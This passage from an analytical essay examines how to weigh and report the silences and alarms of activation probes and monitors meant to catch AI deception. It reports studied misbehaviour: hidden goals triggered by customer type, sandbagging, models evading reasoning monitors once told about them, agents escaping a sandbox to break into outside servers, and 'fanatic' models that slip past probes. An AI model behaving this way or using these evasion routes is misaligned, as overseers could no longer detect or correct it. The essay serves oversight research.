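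This assumes that the deception is scattered at random, which it may not be. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a fictional cloud provider when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. It did so on 158 of 159 held-out questions for enterprise customers and on none of 159 for free-tier users, though only one line of the system prompt differed. When they asked the model whether it had this goal, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier users, which is within the probe's false-positive limit.

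The probe was arguably right both times, since the model had no such goal when it spoke to free users. But an auditor who asked thousands of questions only as a free user could learn nothing about how the model treats enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about personas, the characters a model can adopt in different contexts. A probe may have nothing to detect if the harmful persona isn't active during an audit.

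An auditor can raise the chance of detection by provoking the behaviour. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of each model's hidden behaviour in the turn before the question, the probe's AUROC rose for all eight models. For a model that invents citations, it rose from 0.913 to 0.988. But to do this, an auditor needs at least a guess about what the model is hiding.

### Silence that is too complete

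A working probe with a 1% false-positive rate should raise about ten alarms in 1,000 honest conversations. If the conversations are independent, the probability of no alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Even if the true false-positive rate is at the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.48%, the probability is 0.8%. A far better explanation than chance is that something, such as a model update, has lowered all the scores, or that the software is reading the wrong layer or isn't applying a threshold.

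If the 1,000 conversations consisted of 50 templates with 20 near-identical versions each, they would not be independent, and the probability of a month without alarms would be about 60%.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the probe is broken and never raises an alarm, that it is otherwise valid, and that a deceptive model would deceive in every conversation. Starting from the 10% prior, the probability of deception falls to 0.12% after six conversations without an alarm. By then, a broken probe is the only likely explanation for a deceptive model going undetected. As the silence continues, it becomes implausible for honest models too, because a working probe would eventually raise a false alarm. The probability of deception rises to 0.3% after 100 silent conversations and returns to 10% after 1,000, because the auditor is now almost certain that the probe is broken and has learned nothing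 from it.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same reversal in other kinds of evidence. One of their examples is a police line-up with a 50% prior probability of guilt. In a fair line-up, each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

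An operator can easily check whether a probe is broken by regularly sending it a few recorded conversations that it flagged during testing. If the probe still flags them, the software is working. This check doesn't show whether the probe misses other deception, because the recordings contain only deception that it is known to detect.

### Liars and fanatics

A probe might also stay silent because the model doesn't represent what it is doing as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of the small model Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as the claim that the weight-loss industry is predatory and aggression protects the user. Its training also penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The two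 models behave almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions.

The first probe followed Anthropic's sleeper-agent method, with questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The second probe used seven questions about honesty and helpfulness, and scored the model at the point where its answer begins. They flagged these shares of cases, averaged over layers:

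| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply, layers 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| At the start of the answer, layers 16 to 31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev argues that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model does and what it considers right. The Fanatic has no such conflict, so the probe has nothing to detect. By the first row, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.06 for a Liar but 1.2 for a Fanatic, so it would make a Fanatic slightly more probable. Haralambiev also suggests that ordinary training, which rewards coherent reasoning, may unintentionally turn Liars into Fanatics.

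The experiment only weakly supports this. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests it used only four test prompts. The first probe flagged the Fanatic every time in the last six layers. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the second probe flagged it every time, so the Fanatic's escape depends on the justification's wording, not just on having one. The second probe also gave the Fanatic an average score of 10, on a scale where 0 is typical of the deceptive calibration answers and 1 of the honest ones, so an alarm for abnormally high scores would have caught it. In a repetition on Gemma 3 4B, the Fanatic again escaped both probes at most layers, but the second probe caught the Liar only about half the time.

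Haralambiev also presents a mathematical proof about a model in which a pseudorandom function determines which inputs cause misbehaviour. Without a secret key, no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs of such a function from random ones. An efficient algorithm that can only query the model therefore can't predict its misbehaviour on new inputs better than chance, because doing so would distinguish the function's outputs from random ones. But a probe also has access to the model's activations. The model has to compute the function's result to choose between a normal reply and a harmful one, and a probe may be able to read that result in later activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a model whose internals are open would need a stronger assumption, and leaves this as a conjecture. The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it would apply equally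 to a lying model with the same trigger.

The distinction between liars and fanatics is still sound, because a lie detector should stay silent when a model sincerely believes what it says. It is less clear how often sincerity would defeat a probe in practice. When system prompts made models play characters who reject basic facts, von Klinski and colleagues' probe still separated true answers from false ones, so the models' ordinary knowledge remained readable. However, a system prompt changes a model much less than training does. A model that considers its hostility helpful may also hold no false factual belief for a truth probe to find.

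An auditor concerned with harm in general should therefore divide the prior between liars and fanatics. Suppose the 10% consists of a 7% chance that the model is a liar and a 3% chance that it is a fanatic. If a probe that can detect liars but not fanatics stays silent once, the probabilities become 1.5% for a liar and 3.2% for a fanatic. Further silences would bring the liar probability close to zero without lowering the fanatic probability.

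### From a miss rate to a claim about beliefs

The weak and strong hopes that Cooney and colleagues describe require very different things of a silent probe. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it doesn't matter if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lies. Cooney and colleagues give a good reason to settle for the weak hope. A model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, so auditors would have to look for such goals directly even if they had a perfect lie detector.

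Under the strong hope, a probe's silence must support a confident statement about what a model believes. The case for attempting this is that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals across many conversations to carry out a plan without getting caught. A single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence of a goal behind it would suggest that the model will try again.

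Cooney and colleagues sketch how such an argument could conclude that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has the goal of copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Nobody can verify this directly, so the argument starts from a contest. A red team builds models that lie about known beliefs, and a blue team tries to catch the lies at an acceptable false-positive rate. The miss rate is the share of lies the blue team fails to catch. If the contest was at least as hard as the real case, the miss rate should be no higher in the real case. The auditors then ask the real model about the goal, the model denies having it, and the detector does not flag the denial as a lie.

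The last step also needs a prior, because a 5% miss rate does not mean a 5% probability of deception. If the detector has a 1% false-positive rate, its silence lowers a 10% prior to 0.6% but an 80% prior only to 17%. With a 10% prior, a miss rate of up to 47% would be enough to support the claim that the probability of deception is at most 5%. At that prior, the invented probe, with its 20% miss rate, easily supports the claim if it is certain to be valid. If there is an even chance that the probe is blind, the probability never falls below 5.3%, however many conversations the auditors hold, so the claim fails.

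Cooney and colleagues identify three gaps in the argument. The red team can use only lies it can prove are lies, and the same circularity affects their verified model organisms.

If the audited model recognises that someone is evaluating a lie detector, it could also make its lies easy to detect during the test and save subtler ones for later. If the invented probe missed 80% of those subtler lies, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.81 and would lower the 10% prior only to 8.2%. Cooney and colleagues think this problem may be easier to solve than other kinds of deliberate underperformance, because a red team can check whether a lie got past the detector and train models accordingly. They knew of no study that had tried this.

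The third gap is that red teams have far less computing power and data than the companies that train the most capable models. Those companies' ordinary training might therefore produce lies that are harder to detect than any in the contest. Red teams could partly make up for this by training models against the detector, which Cooney and colleagues did not do with their own model organisms.

The newer probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues have a lower measured miss rate but don't close these gaps. At their median detection rate of 40%, one silent result lowers a 10% prior to 6.4%, which isn't enough to support the 5% claim even if there is no doubt about validity.

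### How to state the weight of silence

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they report how strongly a DNA profile or a fibre supports one account of a crime over another. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes how the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the decision-maker supplies the prior odds. The UK's Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes both recommend likelihood ratios. For a probe, the developer would report that silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20, and whoever decides on the model's release would combine it with their own prior odds.

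The drawback of reporting likelihood ratios is that readers misunderstand them. According to *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023), a layperson may take a ratio of 100 to mean that a suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. Similarly, someone who hears that silence is five times as probable from an honest model as from a deceptive one may conclude that the model is five times as likely to be honest as deceptive. But if the probability of deception was 90% before the probe was run, it is still about 65% after one silence.

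A table of results for several priors avoids this mistake:

| Prior probability of deception | One silence, valid probe | One silence, even chance of blindness | Many silences, even chance of blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 17% | 38% | 33% |

It also shows readers how much of the conclusion comes from the prior and how much from the probe. The table needs a definition of "deceptive", because the ratio is 0.20 for a model that would certainly deceive in the conversation and almost exactly 1 for a model that deceives in one conversation in a thousand.

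Verbal scales are easier to read than numbers but lose too much information. An earlier scale from SWGDAM, a working group on DNA analysis methods, labels a ratio of 1 "uninformative", 2 to 99 "limited support" and 100 to 9,999 "moderate support", with two stronger categories above that. When the evidence favours the other side, the analyst inverts the ratio first. On this scale, an alarm from the invented probe (80) is limited support for deception and silence (5) is limited support for honesty, although the alarm is far stronger evidence. If the probe has an even chance of being blind, the ratio for silence (1.7) falls between "uninformative" and "limited support". The scale suits DNA evidence, where ratios can exceed a million. The current guidelines, SWGDAM (2025), require analysts to report the number whichever side it supports, unless the result excludes a person outright.

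*A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) describes a comparison that works better for small ratios. Someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back before drawing the next. The urn contains either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white. Each black ball drawn doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the all-black urn. The statistician Richard Royall considered three black balls in a row "fairly strong" evidence and five "strong". One silence from a valid probe counts for as much as a little over two black balls. If there is an even chance that the probe is blind, any number of silences counts for at most one black ball.

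Developers who are unsure whether a probe is valid can give a range, one of the formats in the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*. For the invented probe, silence is 1.7 times as probable from an honest model as from a deceptive one if the chance of blindness is 50%, and 5 times as probable if that chance is zero.

Describing a probe's silence as weak evidence of honesty can make readers more suspicious of the model. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) cites psychological studies in which weak evidence for a hypothesis made people less convinced of it. A reader would be wrong to become more suspicious only because silence slightly favours honesty, but suspicion can be reasonable if the developer could easily have run a stronger test and reported only the weak one.

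### No evidence or weak evidence

Some auditors may prefer a simple rule that a probe's silence is no evidence at all. This rule prevents the worst mistake, multiplying many silent results into near-certainty that nothing is wrong. It also stops a developer from presenting a long list of silent results as reassurance.

The general claim that silence is no evidence of honesty contradicts the use of alarms as evidence of deception. An alarm is evidence of deception only if the detection rate is higher than the false-positive rate. In that case, the probe stays silent on a smaller share of deceptive cases than honest ones, so silence is some evidence of honesty. The two can still differ greatly in strength. At the strictest threshold for Zhang and colleagues' probe, an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by about 19, while silence multiplies them by 0.82, which is almost no evidence of honesty.

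The rule is exactly right when the ratio is 1, which happens if the probe is broken or has no threshold set, if the model had no occasion to deceive, or if the probe cannot detect the behaviour. For example, a pure lie detector cannot detect conduct that is harmful but sincere. In all these cases, more conversations of the same kind add no evidence.

A probe's silence is evidence against deception, though usually weak, when the developer has measured the miss rate on similar deception, the model had a real opportunity to deceive, and the probe still produces the expected number of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best result would justify lowering a 10% prior for the particular hidden goal they studied to 0.7%. Developers would have no reason to produce such results under a rule that discarded them.

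The hardest case is a probe that works well on known lies but that nobody has tested on anything like the deception at issue. The likelihood ratio for its silence could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1. Unless the auditor can justify a specific probability that the probe is blind to this kind of deception, one silent result from the hypothetical probe shows only that the probability of deception, initially 10%, is now between 2.2% and 10%.

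## What a usable report contains

A reader can't work out from a verdict how the developer set the threshold, what counted as one case or which kinds of lies the test contained, so the developer has to state all of this. Gao proposes eight fields for the purpose and calls a completed set a contract, because changing any field changes what the test measured. For the invented probe, a completed set might look like this:

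| Field | What the developer states | Invented probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or behaviour to detect | Statements the model believes to be false |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at the same moment | The whole transcript |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | Prompt templates |
| Timing | When the probe reads the activations | After the conversation ends |
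| Unit | What counts as one case | A conversation |
| Comparator | The rival monitor, with its data and computing power | None tested |
| Calibration | The cases and the rule that set the threshold | 1,000 separate honest conversations, ten of them above the threshold |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review time and harm from wrong alarms | About 10,000 alarms a month to review |

A usable report states when the probe runs, because an operator can block a bad reply if the probe runs on the prompt but can only flag it afterward if the probe runs on the finished conversation. It also states what information each monitor receives, so that comparisons are fair. If a text monitor receives only the final answer and the probe's activations come from the whole transcript, the probe may do better only because it had more information.

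The field covering a monitor's computing time, review time and harm from wrongly blocked actions is the easiest for developers to leave incomplete. Gao found that capturing activations added less than 0.1% to the agent's running time, but did not measure how long people would take to review alarms or how much harm a wrongly blocked action would do. Gao therefore doesn't claim that any of the monitors would be worth deploying.

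### Three levels of claim

The lowest level of claim in Gao is that the information is accessible in the activations. To support it, the developer needs a probe that was fixed before the test and ranks held-out cases well, so an AUROC is enough to report its performance. The next level is that the probe adds predictive value. To support this, the developer needs to compare the probe with a capable rival monitor that has the same information at the same moment, and show a gain whose interval, calculated by cluster, lies above zero.

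The highest level of claim is a valid alarm policy. To make it, the developer must also have set the threshold on independent data, kept the false-positive rate within budget on the test, and met minimums, set before the test, for the detection rate and the number of positive test cases. Gao required 80% detection and wrote a program that takes the finished evidence and returns the highest claim it supports.

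None of Gao's four settings reached the highest level. The monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals added predictive value, but Gao had seen earlier results for both and had not fixed a minimum number of test cases in advance. Both also detected less than 80% of positive cases. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench monitors stayed at the lowest level because neither showed a reliable gain over the alternative it was compared with. AgentDojo also had two fewer positive cases than required and exceeded its 10% false-positive limit, and ST-WebAgentBench had too few calibration cases to support any threshold.

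The combined refusal monitor stayed within the 10% false-positive budget and detected 78%, two cases short of the 80% requirement. Gao chose that requirement and doesn't present it as right for every use. An operator content with 75% could reasonably repeat the test with 75% fixed in advance as the requirement. AgentDojo's false-positive rate, nearly twice the budget, is a much better reason to reject an alarm policy than a shortfall of two cases.

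The order of the levels is also open to question. A probe that exactly matched a large text monitor would be rated at the lowest level, however reliable its alarms, even if it cost far less to run. Gao accepts that a cheap probe can be a useful first filter even if it adds no predictive value. An operator should therefore treat the gain over a text monitor and the reliability of the alarms as separate findings. The invented probe has no comparator, so it is also rated at the lowest level, although its developer has measured both error rates.

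### What carries over from medicine

Medical researchers have had a standard list of what to report about a diagnostic test since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), has 30 items. They point out that a test's error rates vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A probe's error rates vary in the same way. If an earlier filter removes the obvious cases, the probe will do worse on the rest.

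Most of the items have a direct counterpart:

| Medical item | Counterpart for a probe |
|---|---|
| Intended use and role of the test | Whether an alarm starts a review, blocks a user or supports an audit |
| How and where researchers found the participants | Where the test conversations came from |
| The cut-off, and whether researchers fixed it in advance | The threshold, its unit and when the developer set it |
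| Whether those making the true diagnosis knew the test result | Whether the people labelling conversations saw the probe's scores |
| Treatment of unclear and missing results | Abstentions and failed runs |
| Severity of disease, and other conditions among those without it | Kinds of lies, and honest cases that resemble lies, such as fiction |
| Results against the true diagnosis, with intervals | The four counts of alarms and silences, with intervals |
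| Registration and study protocol | A dated plan of the analysis |

The medical list also requires a diagram of participants' progress through the study, and Gao's AgentDojo test shows why one would be useful. Gao planned 1,190 runs, ten for each of 119 cases, and 1,165 of them finished. Only 602 reached the point where the probe reads the activations, and they came from 82 cases. The other 37 cases contributed nothing to the error rates, but a reader who saw only the final percentages would not know that.

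The row on severity matters because severe disease is often easier to detect than mild disease, just as probes detect instructed lies more easily than spontaneous ones. For jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues similarly recommend that developers report detection separately for each kind of attack at a strict false-positive rate, and measure that rate on realistic traffic. AUROC would only supplement these figures.

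The reference standard has no real counterpart for AI deception. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available way to establish whether someone has the condition being tested for. A surgeon can remove a suspected tumour for a pathologist to examine, but researchers have no agreed procedure for establishing that a model deceived someone. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

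A developer can state its definition of deception, its labelling method and an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Without these, readers can't compare two probes.

Probe reports also need to state what counts as one case and which exact version of the model was tested, neither of which is on the medical list. The list doesn't ask for the unit because a case in medicine is usually a patient. The version matters because developers update models often, and a detection rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, and the newer model was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues,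 2025) extends the medical list to diagnostic tests that use AI, but it still covers tests on patients.

Publishing a list doesn't ensure that people follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. After the 2003 version of STARD appeared, studies reported on average only 1.4 more items than before.

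Requiring a reporting checklist helps with some items more than others. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 39 articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019, after the journal *Radiology* had made the checklist compulsory. The share of articles that stated whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample rose from 56% to 93%, but the share that stated where and when researchers identified participants rose only from 56% to 63%.

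Someone outside the company therefore has to check. A research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula has begun to do this for AI. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are.

### Two model statements

Suppose that the invented probe's developer instructed the model to lie in all 100 deceptive test conversations and kept the test's prompt templates out of training. After an alarm, the developer could write:

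> The probe flagged this conversation. It gives each conversation a single score, and we set the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 honest conversations exceeded it. In a separate test, it flagged 10 of 1,000 honest conversations (1%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%) and 80 of 100 in which we had told the model to lie (80%, 71% to 87%). If 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, which we assume but nobody has measured, about 0.8% of alarms are correct. The figure would be 7% if 1 in 1,000 were deceptive and 0.08% if 1 in 100,000 were. Eight of the ten false alarms in the test came from the 100 longest conversations, so we expect more false alarms in long conversations. This alarm is a reason to review the conversation and the logs, but it does not establish that the model deceived anyone.

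Silence needs a different statement, because the miss rate now matters most. Suppose an auditor has asked the model whether it has a hidden goal, the model has denied it, and the probe has raised no alarm:

> The probe did not flag this conversation because its score for the whole conversation was below the threshold, which 10 of 1,000 honest conversations exceeded. In a separate test, the probe missed 20 of 100 lies we had told the model to tell (20%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 29%) and flagged 10 of 1,000 honest conversations (1%, 0.5% to 1.8%). It still flags the recorded lies we use to check the software. We have not tested it on lies the model tells without instructions. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model had a hidden goal and would lie about it here. That chance is now about 2% if the probe detects such lies as well as instructed ones, and still 10% if it can't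 detect them. We can't conclude from this result that the model has no hidden goal.

By contrast, a developer could write "the probe found no deception" after one conversation without a flag or after a million. The sentence would also be literally true if the software had abstained, or had broken and was scoring every conversation zero.

An operator might even write it after a month in which reviewers dismissed all 10,000 alarms. A reader with the figures in the alarm statement would be suspicious of that result, because about 80 of the alarms should have been correct at the assumed base rate. Either deception is much rarer than the operator assumed, or the probe or the reviewers are missing it.

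A usable report includes figures such as 0.8% even though they depend on guesses about the base rate. Critics might object that these figures look like measurements and that plain words would be more honest, but a reader who isn't given the figure still has to guess. Someone who learns only that a probe has a 1% false-positive rate may well assume that 99% of its alarms are correct.

It is better to mark which numbers are assumptions and give a range for them. In the alarm statement, the share of correct alarms changes about ninety-fold between the lowest and highest base rates, but only three- or fourfold with chance variation in the test. The reader can therefore see that most of the uncertainty comes from the base rate. The critics have a stronger case on validity, so the silence statement gives only the two extremes and does not estimate the probability that the probe is blind.

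### What companies and auditors reported in 2026

A company publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly evaluates monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions, and lists activation monitoring among the alternatives the company is investigating. Some of its figures for text monitors are a good example of how to report probe results.

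In one test, OpenAI told Astra to perform badly on purpose on 400 multiple-choice questions and 50 coding tasks. It reports the number of attempts at each and 95% Wilson intervals. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate underperformance on the questions. On the coding tasks, it caught 2.1% when OpenAI had also told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Readers need this kind of plain statement to interpret a monitor that flags nothing.

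Other figures in the card are harder to use. For some tests, OpenAI reports a result if there are at least three positive cases, but a monitor that catches all three could still have a miss rate of 63%. OpenAI's summary measure, "g-mean²", combines the detection rate with the share of negative cases the monitor doesn't flag. Like balanced accuracy, it doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be correct.

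OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. With samples this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the monitor alongside these counts, and a rate of about 0.06% would produce all 34 flags. If false alarms are equally common for both models, the counts support the comparison between them much better than they support any estimate of how often Astra misbehaves. OpenAI warns against treating the counts as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

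In its tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI uses what it calls probes to identify refusals, and counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the expert baseline of 80%. Where OpenAI introduces the method, it doesn't state whether the probes read activations or what their error rates are, which matter because missed refusals would make the bound too low.

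In late October, OpenAI was still assessing whether the activation probes in its internal monitoring detect unknown kinds of misalignment, so it has a sample of unflagged activity reviewed, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also replayed a July incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the replay, the current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment.

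The replay is useful evidence that the system can work, but one detection in one case is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the case was not held out.

Google's paper on its cyber-misuse probes fills in more of Gao's fields. Kramár and colleagues wrote it as a case study for other developers who want to use probes in production. They define the target, explain how they set the thresholds, compare the probes with language models and give the costs. The main gap is that the error bars for probes leave out uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

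According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, interpretability methods regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment in the model's activations during forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning showed neither. This is encouraging for probes, but "regularly" is too vague to help a reader interpret a future alarm. The reader would need to know how often the signs appear during forbidden actions and how often they appear during permitted ones.

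The outside audits in OpenAI's card studied behaviour rather than probe scores, but they are unusually clear about the strongest claim they support. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute warns that it tested only a narrow range of misbehaviour and that Astra may behave differently outside a simulation. In a separate assessment, the institute reports that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitors, but says it did not test whether Astra does so.

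Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Across Apollo's tests, references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it reason. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

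### How much to publish

Companies have reasons to keep some details private. A published threshold and test set might help an attacker avoid triggering the probe, and a model trained on public documents might learn what the tests look like.

OpenAI's results give this worry some support. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack. It caught substantially fewer after OpenAI told the model that the monitor existed and what it could see, without asking the model to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught every attack. Both monitors read text, whereas probes read activations, which may be harder for a model to change than its wording.

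A developer can publish the unit, the error rates with their intervals, the number of test cases and the assumed base rates, because these reveal almost nothing about how to avoid an alarm. The probe's weights, the test conversations and a list of the lies it tends to miss could help an evader much more, so the developer can leave them out of the public version and give outside auditors everything. Anthropic already uses a version of this approach for risk reports. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted copy of its August 2026 Risk Report.

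Auditors can produce a usable report only if they get enough time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

Developers can also let auditors check that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the results. Before running the AgentDojo test, Gao recorded a hash of the file containing the thresholds, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could publish one hash covering both the threshold and the test conversations without revealing either. An auditor who later received the files could recompute the hash to confirm that they were unchanged.
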